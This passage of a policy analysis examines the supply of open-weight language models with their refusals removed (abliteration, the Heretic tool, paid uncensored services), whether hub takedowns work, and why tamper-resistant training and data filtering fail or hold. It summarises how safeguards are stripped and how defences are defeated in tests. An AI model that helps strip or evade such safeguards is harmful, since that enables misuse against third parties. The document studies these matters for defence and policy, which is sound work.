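| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Published October 2025 | Repositories of models with altered safeguards | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Stripped models, without copies | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Stripped models, copies, blends with other models, and related datasets | 12,360 |
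| WXXI News | 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| NCITE | September 2026 | Abliterated models | More than 5,000 |

NCITE's figure for September is lower than the one WXXI News had published months earlier. Perhaps the two searches used different terms, or one included more copies. A difference of a thousand models between counts of supposedly the same thing shows how much the totals depend on the search. The count of 8,608 predates Heretic, so the tool did not create this supply.

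Philipp Emanuel Weidmann claimed in The Irish Times that there were 3,500 Heretic models, a figure that is similarly hard to interpret because 10a Labs' data imply only about 820 by early March. Weidmann may have counted at a later date or included copies, and 10a Labs may have missed some models. But his figure is larger than 10a Labs' total for all methods combined over 26 months, so it probably isn't a count of separate acts of removal.

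Even by 10a Labs' broadest count, these models make up fewer than one in 200 of the public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (2026) puts the total number of repositories at 2,669,509 on 28 February 2026.

The number of published models is also a poor measure of private use. Orr (2026) reports in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* that 17,800 GitHub users had starred Heretic, which is roughly like bookmarking it, by 17 April. That is about a hundred times the roughly 180 people who had published models made with it by early March. Many of those who starred it probably never ran it. But someone who removes a model's safeguards to commit a crime has no reason to upload the result, and none of the counts would include that person.

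### Tests of the tool

Upload counts reflect what the keenest users did, so they don't show whether a newcomer can remove a model's safeguards. The best public evidence on that is a test in which the *Financial Times*, working with Alice, removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The modified model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison.

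This shows that the work no longer takes a specialist, but it is one demonstration, and a security company was involved. The newspaper did not describe the computer it used or say how large the model was. Meta's official release of Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, and even a compressed copy takes up 35 GB. The journalists either owned or rented a computer with far more memory than a typical laptop, or they worked with a smaller version. Noam Schwartz's claim that a $400 laptop is enough is plausible only for small models.

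Iftach Orr, Alice's co-founder and chief technology officer, describes a broader test in which the company used Heretic on six models and gave the original and stripped versions 110 dangerous prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons, malware and phishing. The originals consistently refused, while the stripped versions answered 96–100% of the prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron went from refusing every prompt to answering every one. Orr concludes that the strength of the original safety training makes no difference to the result, though six models are too few to establish that in general.

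Alice's rates are higher than the 74.1% that Sokhansanj found for models released before Heretic. This suggests that people who use the tool don't get clearly worse results, at least on this measure, but the prompts and models differed, so it does not prove that automation made removal more thorough. A model can also comply with every request and still give wrong answers, and Alice's published summary does not include how many of the answers would have worked.

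To measure the drop in difficulty directly, researchers could give one group of people with no experience Heretic and another only the instructions available in 2024, then record how many in each group succeed and how long they take. Unlike a ten-minute newsroom test or a count of uploads, this trial would show how many people the old methods kept out.

The benefit of a removal tool such as Heretic also depends on how firmly the original model refuses. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, attracted interest on hacking forums in 2026. Some hackers got around its limits with very basic wording tricks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Heretic would have saved them little effort. It is more useful to people who want a model with stronger safeguards to comply every time, so that they don't have to find a new wording for each request.

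### What is still difficult with large models

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism accepts that removal becomes harder as models grow. He says that at the scale of the leading models, the outcome is uncertain and the stripped version often performs worse.

A model's size does not guarantee protection, however. Hadley says that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of their release, and he cites experiments by Vadym Hadetskyi and colleagues on Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, as evidence that removal can work at that scale. But researchers who succeed with a trillion-parameter model have equipment and expertise that most of Heretic's users lack. In July 2026 Hadley also said that nobody outside the companies could tell whether this would work on the newest and largest models.

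Damage to the rest of the model may be subtle. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) examined 21,600 decisions under uncertainty and found that abliteration changes more than a model's refusals. The effect was on how models decide, so it need not make them worse at writing code or explaining chemistry. But it casts doubt on the assumption that an abliterated model is otherwise the same as the original.

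Anyone can ask a model a forbidden question to see whether it still refuses, but checking whether its answers have become less accurate takes knowledge of the subject or a proper set of tests. An unskilled person who removes a model's refusals would therefore have difficulty noticing a loss of accuracy, and might act on a wrong answer that the model states confidently.

Heretic does not reduce the memory that a model needs, which helps explain why 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' data fall between 3 and 8 billion parameters. A 4-bit copy of a model that size takes 1.5 to 4 GB and fits on an ordinary laptop. Hardware is unlikely to be the only reason, since small models are also quicker to process and developers publish many of them. Still, the concentration suggests that most of this activity involves models that know less and reason less well than the largest ones.

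### Paying someone else to run the model

A person without the hardware can pay a company that has it. By 8 September 2026, a start-up in Palo Alto was selling access to a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, that it had stripped of refusal behavior. Z.AI had published the weights only two weeks earlier, on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), the start-up runs the model itself and charges for use, but does not let customers download it. Customers can use the model through a web browser, so they need neither a powerful computer nor any knowledge of abliteration.

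The company advertises the model for testing computer systems by attacking them, and for similar work that other models refuse. It says that everything apart from the refusals is intact, including the model's reasoning and coding abilities, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Fafuła's results are a reason to test that claim independently. Some of the demand for such models is clearly legitimate. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology.

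Similar services existed before this one. 10a Labs describes another company that sells several stripped models, including one made with Heretic, alongside mainstream ones. The company charges $0.20 per million tokens, or fragments of words, for text sent to one of its stripped models. At that price, a hundred-page document costs about a cent. For an occasional user, this reduces the running cost *r* from the price of a machine to a small usage fee.

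By selling access to an open-weight model, however, the Palo Alto company has in effect turned it back into a closed one, because the company can see what customers ask, close their accounts and set limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models will not write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

An operator that can monitor its customers may still choose not to. SC Media, citing TechCrunch, reported that the company offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own guardrails, and that it is working on ways to prevent violence but had not introduced robust identity checks. Without those checks, closing an account for misuse may achieve little, because the same person can open another. The company's co-founder argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to keep up with them. Some cybersecurity firms find such services useful, while others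 prefer to adapt existing models themselves.

People who want to misuse a model can therefore either run a small one in private or use a much more capable one and trust its operator, a stranger, with their requests. Someone planning a serious crime has good reason to worry about sharing those requests, but someone sending scam messages may not care, especially if the operator asks for no proof of identity.

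Not every service that calls itself uncensored depends on a stripped model. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* links one of them to Grok, xAI's commercial model. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, complained in that report that criminals can now buy frontier-level AI for $12.99 a month. If a service of this kind passes its customers' requests to a commercial model, it does not use Heretic, and either the service or the model's developer could cut those customers off.

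### Which parts of the barrier fell

Automated tools have most reduced the skill needed to remove the safeguards from a small or medium-sized model. This used to require a working knowledge of the model's internals, but now a person only has to install a program and follow short instructions. The process is also faster, taking minutes for some models. The lower computing cost matters less, because $200 was never much of an obstacle to anyone who knew what to do.

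People who run models themselves still need as much memory as before, and paid services remove that need only for customers willing to let someone else run the model. Getting a good result from the largest models still seems to take expertise, although the quick appearance of a stripped GLM-5.3 suggests that commercial teams can manage it. The tools also don't help users judge whether an answer is correct.

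Hundreds of people could already strip models before Heretic, as the release view would suggest, and they shared the results. The access view is right that people without their skill can now do the same, but they gain little from the tool if someone has already uploaded a stripped copy of the model they want.

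## What model hubs and code hosts add, and whether takedowns work

Many people can't run a stripped model as first uploaded, because at full precision it needs more memory than their computers have. Other users therefore compress it, local registries list it, and programmers build applications on it. A local registry is a catalogue from which a program on the user's computer fetches ready-to-run models. These additions lower *d*, the effort of finding and installing a stripped model, and increase the number of copies a host would have to delete to make the model hard to get again.

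### From upload to application

10a Labs gives the fullest account of this chain in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific producers had published. They used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidate repositories they found, and it rejected 30% as false hits. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of stripped models with others, and 178 datasets.

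Most people who compress models don't strip them. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 accounts that had published compressed copies, but only 24% of the producers of stripped models had done so. Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average, but one popular producer's 192 originals had about 1,800, or more than nine each.

Three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies. The largest takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussion threads, so someone who finds a stripped model too big for their laptop can ask there for a compressed copy.

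It is less clear how many people use these copies. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj found that compressed versions made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads, and concluded that most of them are there as infrastructure. But the 10.1% figure seems too low. He inferred compression from uploaders' labels, which are often missing, and the largest account in his data, with 21.5% of all downloads, is also the one 10a Labs lists as the biggest maker of compressed copies. If most of what that account hosts is compressed, compressed copies would account for roughly a fifth of downloads or more.

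Copies on other people's accounts may also be easier to download discreetly. Some developers require users to log in before downloading a model. Sokhansanj points out that third parties who host the same model, or a version of it, need not require this, so users can download it without the developer tracking them.

A model may move from the hub to a local registry, where installing it usually takes one command. 10a Labs searched GitHub and, from 44,705 candidate repositories, identified 1,643 applications that use a stripped model, recommend one or have one as the default. The instructions for 43% of these applications mention the same local registry, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. 30% of the applications use a single family of stripped models, mainly because it is available in that registry by default, according to 10a Labs.

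Programmers published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, months before Heretic's release and the jump in newly stripped models that followed, so Heretic can't have started it. Programmers apparently already had enough stripped models to choose from and were waiting for ones that were easy to install.

10a Labs credits the registry, which matured at about the same time. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on the timing. Open-weight models were also improving in 2025, and AI coding assistants made it easier to write applications of every kind. A count of ordinary chatbot applications over the same months would help separate these causes, but 10a Labs does not report one. It also did not search the registry itself, and instead inferred the registry's importance from what programmers wrote in their instructions.

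Most of the applications have probably reached few people. Together they have about 11,600 stars on GitHub, an average of seven each, and more than a third of the stars belong to 109 applications built on one producer's models. Another 110 applications mention the messaging service Telegram. These matter despite their small number because people can talk to a stripped model through a Telegram bot without installing anything.

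Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for commercial websites that used uncensored models. They began with 853 AI websites that advertised uncensored services and judged that 188 probably used such models. They could identify the models behind 65, and 52 of these sites used at least one uncensored open-weight model. Most of the 52 also offered ordinary or closed models. Licences did little to restrain the operators, since about a quarter of the uncensored models they used had licences that ruled out such commercial use.

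Companies also add to the supply. 10a Labs found one company selling stripped models alongside mainstream ones. The company had commissioned one of the stripped models from a well-known producer, and volunteers then made 73 compressed copies of it. Those copies will remain available even if the company closes or withdraws the model.

### Why the totals differ

Lin and colleagues found 11,598 uncensored models in data from July 2025. Two months later, Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories. The later figure is lower because the researchers searched differently and counted different things.

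Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated" in names, tags and descriptions, then filtered out models that do not generate text. This search is easy to repeat, but it misses models whose refusals were removed if their uploaders used other words. It may also include models whose refusals were never removed, because the search terms included "roleplay", and a model can be made for writing fiction with the user without removing its refusals.

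Lin and colleagues wanted to find models with vague descriptions. They also started with a keyword search, which produced most of their 17,104 candidates. They then mapped these models and 1,309 datasets, linking any two items where one had been made from the other. If a model's description doesn't mention safeguards but lists a dataset of toxic material among its sources, that link is a strong hint. They trained a neural network on labelled examples to combine such hints with each model's own description.

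The network correctly classified 98.9% of 2,436 models with known labels, compared with 74.2% for keywords alone. This comparison probably makes the network look better than it is, since the researchers could only label models whose descriptions made their status reasonably clear, and the method is meant for the unclear ones. They also tested 84 of the models labelled uncensored and judged all of them to be uncensored. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3.5% even if those 84 were a random sample, and they were not quite random, because the researchers picked 12 for each of four ways of making such models and then added their parent models.

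The definition of "uncensored" matters more than the error rate. Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any. Their most downloaded "uncensored" model is the original Mistral 7B, which its developer released without moderation mechanisms. Based on their figures, seven ordinary releases from Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI account for about 40% of the downloads in their data. Nobody removed safeguards from these seven models, so their downloads aren't evidence of demand for models with safeguards removed.

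| | Lin and colleagues | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the data | July 2025 | September 2025 | Early March 2026 |
| Method | Keywords, then links between models and datasets | Keywords and filtering rules | Keywords and known producers, then an AI classifier |
| Total | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| Share that are compressed copies | 75% | 47.5% | 66% |
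| Models left without compressed copies | About 3,000 | About 4,500 | About 4,000 |
| Main reason for doubt | Includes models that never had safeguards | Depends on uploaders' wording | Nobody checked the classifier against human judgement |

The last total includes the 178 datasets, which the row on remaining models leaves out, and counts only repositories published since January 2024. Without compressed copies, each study's count is a few thousand models. That count better measures how much choice a user has, but a host planning takedowns would have to deal with the larger totals.

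None of the three totals covers the whole supply. 10a Labs looked only at Hugging Face and public repositories on GitHub, so it missed other hubs, private repositories and direct downloads. GitHub also returns at most 1,000 results per search, which cut off some of the Chinese and Japanese results.

Lin and colleagues checked five other hubs and found 3,826 (33%) of the models they studied there, nearly all on two of the hubs. The descriptions showed that the models had come from Hugging Face. This is better evidence than the 10a Labs study provides that deleting a model from Hugging Face would leave copies elsewhere, although many of these may be the ordinary models that Lin and colleagues counted as uncensored.

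### What the hosts forbid

Hugging Face's content policy targets harmful purposes and harmful content. The version dated 10 April 2025 was still in force in August 2026, when ConductAtlas, an archive of online platforms' terms, captured it. According to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, the policy prohibits, among other things, sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, and the publication of private information without permission. It also forbids malicious code, unauthorised access to computer systems, and models built for these purposes.

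One clause goes further and requires uploaders to take appropriate steps beforehand to minimise the risk that anyone could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this a duty of Australian users. Someone who removes a model's refusals would have trouble arguing that they had met this duty unless they had added some other protection.

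The Hugging Face prohibitions that ConductAtlas lists do not mention the removal of refusals as such, and a model without refusals can serve lawful purposes. Lin and colleagues therefore go too far in treating every upload of an uncensored model as a breach of the company's policy. However, Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate other material case by case, so it could act against such models without changing its rules.

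Hugging Face's public explanations suggest why it has not adopted a blanket ban. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company says that models are hard to moderate because they change quickly and can produce such varied output, and that it weighs the tensions in each context. *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent the central idea. Consent is a useful test for a model that makes sexual images of a real person, who can be asked, but it is of little use for a model that will explain how to write malware, because the eventual victims are unknown when the model is uploaded.

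Hugging Face promises to act immediately on clear violations, and can delete content or close an account. But according to Lin and colleagues, it doesn't look for uncensored models itself and intervenes only when users report them. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This lets the uploader reply, but it may also discourage people from reporting a model if they don't want to confront its maker.

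Lin and colleagues also report that Hugging Face had flagged 16.5% of the uncensored models as violating its policy, with a not-for-all-audiences label. The label is weak evidence of enforcement. Uploaders can add it themselves and visitors can click through it, according to Hugging Face's guidelines as quoted by ConductAtlas. Many flagged models probably carry it because their makers wanted to warn people about sexual content.

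GitHub forbids people from using its site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malware to victims. It allows dual-use code, such as working demonstrations of a security flaw, because defenders study it too. But it may restrict access to such code when someone is using it in an ongoing attack.

A program that removes a model's refusals falls on the permitted side of this line, since running it doesn't attack anyone's computer. Taking down such a program would also achieve less than taking down a model, because the program is tiny compared with a 16 GB model and people can share it by almost any route. However, there may be few programs to remove. Lin and colleagues found 180 abliterated models whose makers named the script they had used, and only six scripts accounted for all of them.

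### Four removals

The largest known removal in the studies involved the second-biggest maker of compressed copies. This account had 936 copies, 11% of the total, when 10a Labs collected its data. It chose models by looking for words such as "uncensored". Its profile and models later disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs does not explain who removed them or why, so this may have been enforcement or the owner's decision.

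10a Labs argues that the removal made little difference because copies persist elsewhere. This is probably true for many of the models, but the researchers did not publish how many of the 936 had another compressed copy. Some owners of ordinary laptops may have lost the only version they could run. Searching Hugging Face again for the same models would show how many had another compressed copy, and would take far less work than the original study.

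Hugging Face's removal of a model in 2026 is a clearer example of enforcement. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company had taken down a model marketed for cyberattacks and left many others up. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the investigation, dates the removal to early October. The deleted model was a version of GLM-5.3 that its developer openly offered for offensive cyber operations.

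The same developer's other models stayed online, including another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. If that claim is right, the two versions may have differed more in their advertising than in what they would do for an attacker. Enforcement based on advertising has some merit, because Hugging Face's policy is about a model's purpose, and an uploader who promotes a model for attacks has made that purpose clear. But an uploader can comply by rewriting the description, which makes the model slightly harder for criminals to find by searching and leaves it just as useful to those who find it.

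When one hub bans a type of model, users can move those models to another hub. In May 2025, Civitai, a hub for image models, banned models made to depict real people. By July, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media. Many could produce sexual images of people without their consent, which Hugging Face's own policy forbids. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, notes that the company says it removes models that breach its policies, but that people have reported uploads capable of making non-consensual material.

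The image models were easy to move because they are usually small add-ons to a larger model, and a community of users had saved them in advance. Stripped language models are bigger, but uploading one to a second hub takes only time and bandwidth. The ban probably reduced what casual visitors to Civitai came across, but it did much less to limit what people could find by searching.

The oldest case is GPT-4chan. In 2022 a YouTuber trained an open model on posts from a 4chan board notorious for racist abuse, let the model post there, and published its weights on Hugging Face. The company first restricted access and then disabled downloads. People could no longer get the model from Hugging Face, but those who already had the weights kept them, and copies circulated elsewhere. Removing a single notorious model that had been online only briefly was also easier than removing thousands of stripped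 models and their compressed copies would be.

These four removals show that copies survive, as the release view would predict. None comes with download figures for all versions of the model before and after the removal, so they don't show how many people gave up looking, which is the number that matters for the access view.

### The arithmetic of deleting copies

Suppose that a host decides to remove a stripped model completely and finds each copy with probability *p*, independently of the others. If there are *n* copies in all, including the original, the probability that it finds every one is

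***p*<sup>*n*</sup>**

In 10a Labs' data, originals have an average of 2.4 compressed copies, so *n* is 3.4. The popular producer's models average 9.4, so *n* is 10.4.

| Chance of finding each copy | Chance that an average model vanishes (*n* = 3.4) | Chance that a popular producer's model vanishes (*n* = 10.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | Less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 70% | 33% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

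If a host found 90% of copies, two out of three of the popular producer's models would still survive. To have a 90% chance of removing such a model, the host would need to find 99% of its copies. Hugging Face relies on users' reports, so it probably finds a far smaller share.

Copies are unevenly distributed across models, which the averages don't show. Some originals have no copies at all, and a host with *p* = 0.9 would have a 90% chance of removing each of those, so the share of all models that vanish should be somewhat higher than 70%. This helps the host only a little, because people tend to copy the models that others want, which makes those models the most likely to survive.

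Independence is a stronger assumption. Compressed copies usually have the original's name in theirs, and Hugging Face often links a copy to the model it came from. A moderator who finds one copy can therefore find many of the others, so complete removal is more likely than the table suggests. But a copy with a new name and no link is hard to find by any method, and may be the one that stays up. The calculation also covers only one hub and leaves out files that people have saved on their own machines.

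### Re-uploading against concentration

People can also put deleted models back. If a host takes *D* days on average to find a copy, and someone takes *R* days to upload it again after each deletion, then the copy is online for this share of the time:

***D* / (*D* + *R*)**

Suppose that re-uploading a removed copy takes 10 days. If the host needs 30 days to find each copy, the model is online 75% of the time. If it needs one day, that falls to 9%. Faster removal helps less when a model is popular and has many copies. If about ten copies came and went independently in this way, at least one would still be online about 63% of the time even with the faster host. This assumes that people are equally persistent in restoring every copy, which they may not be once the novelty has worn off.

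A host can automatically recognise an exact copy of a deleted file by comparing a short code calculated from its contents. Compression changes the contents and therefore the code, so the host would have to rely on names and links or examine the weights themselves to catch new compressed copies.

Copying is concentrated in a few accounts, which makes it easier for a host to limit the supply. 10a Labs concludes that changes at a small number of these accounts would affect more of the supply than similar action against producers, most of whom have published only one model. If Hugging Face had closed the three largest accounts, 4,205 of the 8,164 compressed copies would have gone at once, leaving about 1.1 copies per original instead of 2.4.

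In the earlier calculation, this would raise the chance of removing an average model completely from 70% to 80%, assuming *p* = 0.9 for everything that was left. If the three accounts had made the same share of the popular producer's copies, the chance for one of that producer's models would rise from 33% to 56%.

But closing these accounts would not delete any of the originals, and other people could take over the work. The software for compressing a model is free, and using it requires no knowledge of how refusals work. Lin and colleagues mention a conversion service that runs on Hugging Face. The large accounts probably dominate because they are well organised and take requests, which a newcomer could copy within weeks or months. One of the three biggest accounts has since disappeared, so a follow-up study could check whether anyone has taken its place.

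Closing accounts would also hurt people with no interest in stripped models. The third-largest account has converted more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs counted only 364 of them as compressed copies of stripped models. Closing it would remove a great many ordinary models that fit on cheap computers. A host could delete the 364 and keep the rest, but it would then have to judge each model separately and would lose the advantage of acting against a whole account.

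The registry looks like a better place to make stripped models harder to get, if 10a Labs is right about why the registry's default models are so popular. Programmers who choose whatever takes one command to install may not look for a replacement, so they might use an ordinary model if the registry's operators stopped listing stripped ones. Determined users could still load a file from elsewhere, so delisting would mainly affect people who had no strong preference for a stripped model.

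Takedowns can do little to raise the cost per user of producing stripped models. Even if they cut the average Heretic model's audience by 90%, each user's share of the $200 cost of stripping it would be only about 54 cents. Any effect they have must come through *d*: the time people spend searching, the dead links, and the doubt about whether a file is what its uploader claims.

Some people with criminal aims seem to depend on the public supply. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that referred to 61 of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face. Experienced users told beginners which ones to choose. Forum users could presumably have shared the files themselves, but the hub made that unnecessary. After a takedown, an experienced user would have to find a new source and update the advice, but beginners would have little more to do than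 before.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the access view. Hubs clearly make stripped models easier to get, and so few accounts and catalogues supply them that hosts could disrupt the supply. Hosts that act quickly against a new model with few copies could keep it away from casual users for some time. Once people have copied a model many times, deleting it from one host will probably only send them to another page or hub. Two of the five smaller hubs promised Lin and colleagues that they would improve their services in response to the findings. The Civitai case suggests that if only some hubs do so, the models will collect on the others.

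### The danger to the people who download

Anyone who installs a stripped model is trusting a file from a stranger, often one who uses a pseudonym. Some older model file formats can contain code that runs when the user opens the file, so an attacker could hide malware in a model that otherwise works as advertised. Most developers now use a newer format, which *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes is more secure. The new format does not protect users who also run the uploader's installation script.

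eSafety says that Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, and that users can see the results before they download anything. Such a scan looks for dangerous code, not for missing refusals, so a stripped model can pass it. It is nevertheless a real service to people who use stripped models for lawful research. If takedowns push these models onto forums and file-sharing networks, users will often have to do without the scan.

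A host that wants to deter misuse would welcome some of that added danger, because it also raises *d* for criminals. But criminals who trade on underground forums are used to checking files for malware, so a hobbyist or a student is more likely to open an infected one.

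## Whether safeguards can survive changes to the weights

Because takedowns can't delete copies people have already downloaded, those who hold the release view want developers to make safeguards harder to remove from the original model. Developers can try to train refusals that persist when someone changes the weights. They can also keep dangerous information out of the model, so that if someone removes the refusals, the model will comply with requests but have little information about the subject.

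A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining on a huge body of text, and learns to refuse requests during a much shorter round of later training, called fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues' description of fine-tuning as typically putting a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A little more fine-tuning can then bring those abilities back.

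Researchers have found the same problem with "unlearning", which means training a finished model to forget a subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Rehearsing the attack

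Tamper-resistant training tries to make the wrapper harder to remove by including simulated tampering in the training itself. An early version for large language models was TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced. The developer starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard and repeats four steps:

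1. Copy the model and tamper with the copy, using an attack picked from a prepared set.
2. Measure how unsafe the tampered copy has become.
3. Measure how much ordinary ability the original has lost so far.
4. Adjust the original's weights slightly to improve both measurements.

The training tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

***a* × (unsafety after simulated tampering) + *b* × (loss of ordinary ability)**

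The developer chooses *a* and *b*, which set the balance between the two aims. Without the second term, training could make the model resistant to tampering by ruining it. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting a model with random noise would make it strongly resistant to tampering but useless.

Step 4 is difficult because any change to the original also changes how the attack unfolds. Calculating this effect exactly may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It computes a small change that would make the tampered copy safer, then applies that change to the original.

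The results depended heavily on how "unsafety" was defined. When the researchers simply rewarded the model for increasing the attacker's errors, the errors rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon recovered. For dangerous knowledge, rewarding the tampered copy for being uncertain about the next word worked better, and the resistance eventually lasted for the whole simulated attack.

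Tamirisa and colleagues then tried up to 26 attacks, including many that they had not used in training. They reported that their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and that the model kept its harmless abilities. (In one step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights change once.)

### How the claims fared under outside testing

Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have found that the best defences hold for only several hundred training steps.

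Part of this gap may come from a difference in units, since one step usually covers several examples. At ten examples per step, 300 steps would be 3,000 examples, and the two findings would roughly agree. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) restates the original claims in steps, which makes the drop look larger than Casper and colleagues' wording supports.

But the units don't explain everything. Casper and colleagues also say that testers have consistently undone leading fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of steps, and that longer-lasting methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons partly because two other groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

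Even an honest defender's own tests are likely to make a safeguard look stronger than it is, because the defender has to think of the attacks in advance, while an attacker can keep trying variations until one works. The TamperBench tool simulates this trial and error.

### TamperBench and its limit on lost ability

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination, they ran a 40-trial search, about 7,500 trials in all, and reported the most harmful result. Five of the models were versions of the same Llama 3 model with defences that other researchers had added.

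The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether a model complies with a request and how specific and convincing its answer is, so a score of 0.74 doesn't mean that the model answered 74% of the requests. Hossain and colleagues counted a result only if tampering had lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Even with this limit, every model's worst-case harmfulness score exceeded 0.74.

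The table compares three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. CRL is a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests.

| Version | General-knowledge score before tampering | Worst-case harmfulness after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | About 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CRL | About 0.45 | 0.87 |
| TAR | About 0.18 | 0.76 |

TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the model had lost more than half of its general-knowledge score before anyone tampered with it. Of the 27 percentage points lost, 8 came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from incorrect answers. This loss of capability may also explain some of the improvement in safety, because a less capable model gives less specific and less convincing answers, which lowers its harmfulness score even if it doesn't refuse more often.

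The cap matters because tampering can make a model much less capable. Without it, the most "harmful" version of one Qwen model scored 18% on the general test, down from 59%. That version complied readily but would probably have been of little practical help to a criminal. Anyone who measured only compliance would have counted this as a successful attack and exaggerated the danger.

The 10% cap on lost ability is relative to each model's own starting point. A model that starts at 45% has to stay above 40.5%, while the TAR version, which starts at 18%, only has to stay above 16.2%. The cap therefore does not count the ability that TAR destroyed, so a fair comparison needs both columns of the table. The threshold is also a matter of judgement. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a loss of 20%, harmfulness rose further, and some attackers might accept losing more ability for that increase.

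A general-knowledge test is a reasonable check for broad damage. When a tampered model's score on this test fell by at least 10%, its scores on tests of conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions fell by as much in 79–89% of cases. The general-knowledge test is less informative about whether the model has kept a narrow specialist skill, which may be what an attacker wants.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR reduced average harmfulness under malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences cut the Llama models' general-knowledge scores below 0.1, yet average harmfulness after tampering was still at least 0.70.

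These results mostly concern models with up to 8 billion parameters. The team also ran preliminary tests on one model with 32 billion and another with 70 billion. The tampered versions scored between 0.86 and 0.93, about as high as smaller models from the same families, or higher. Size gave no protection in that range, but the team did not test the largest open-weight models.

The study also covers only defences that make a model refuse. Its nine kinds of tampering don't include abliteration, the method that Heretic automates, so it doesn't show how a defence would fare against Heretic. But even a defence that withstood abliteration would still be vulnerable, since an attacker can choose another method.

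### Protection against accidents

Some people remove safeguards without meaning to. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records and find that it refuses fewer harmful requests. In TamperBench, even harmless training data raised models' harmfulness scores. After such training, the average score for Llama 3 was 0.35 without a defense and 0.26 with the CRL defense.

Defences also did better against much weaker deliberate tampering, which used little training and only a small share of harmful material. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence for this kind of tampering, it reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness score after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every model with a tuned defence still scored 0.82 or above.

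Tamper-resistant training may thus be useful to a company that adapts a model in good faith and wants it to keep refusing harmful requests, but someone who wants to remove the refusals can get around it by training for longer.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If the training data never contained the dangerous facts, fine-tuning cannot uncover them, so an attacker has to teach the model those facts from scratch.

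O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used the same design and amount of text for each, but removed material related to biological threats from some models' training data.

Their full filter has two stages. A quick search first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain fewer than two and need no further checks. A small language model then classifies the rest, separating documents that contain the unwanted knowledge from those that are only about biology. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors, and the second stage used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

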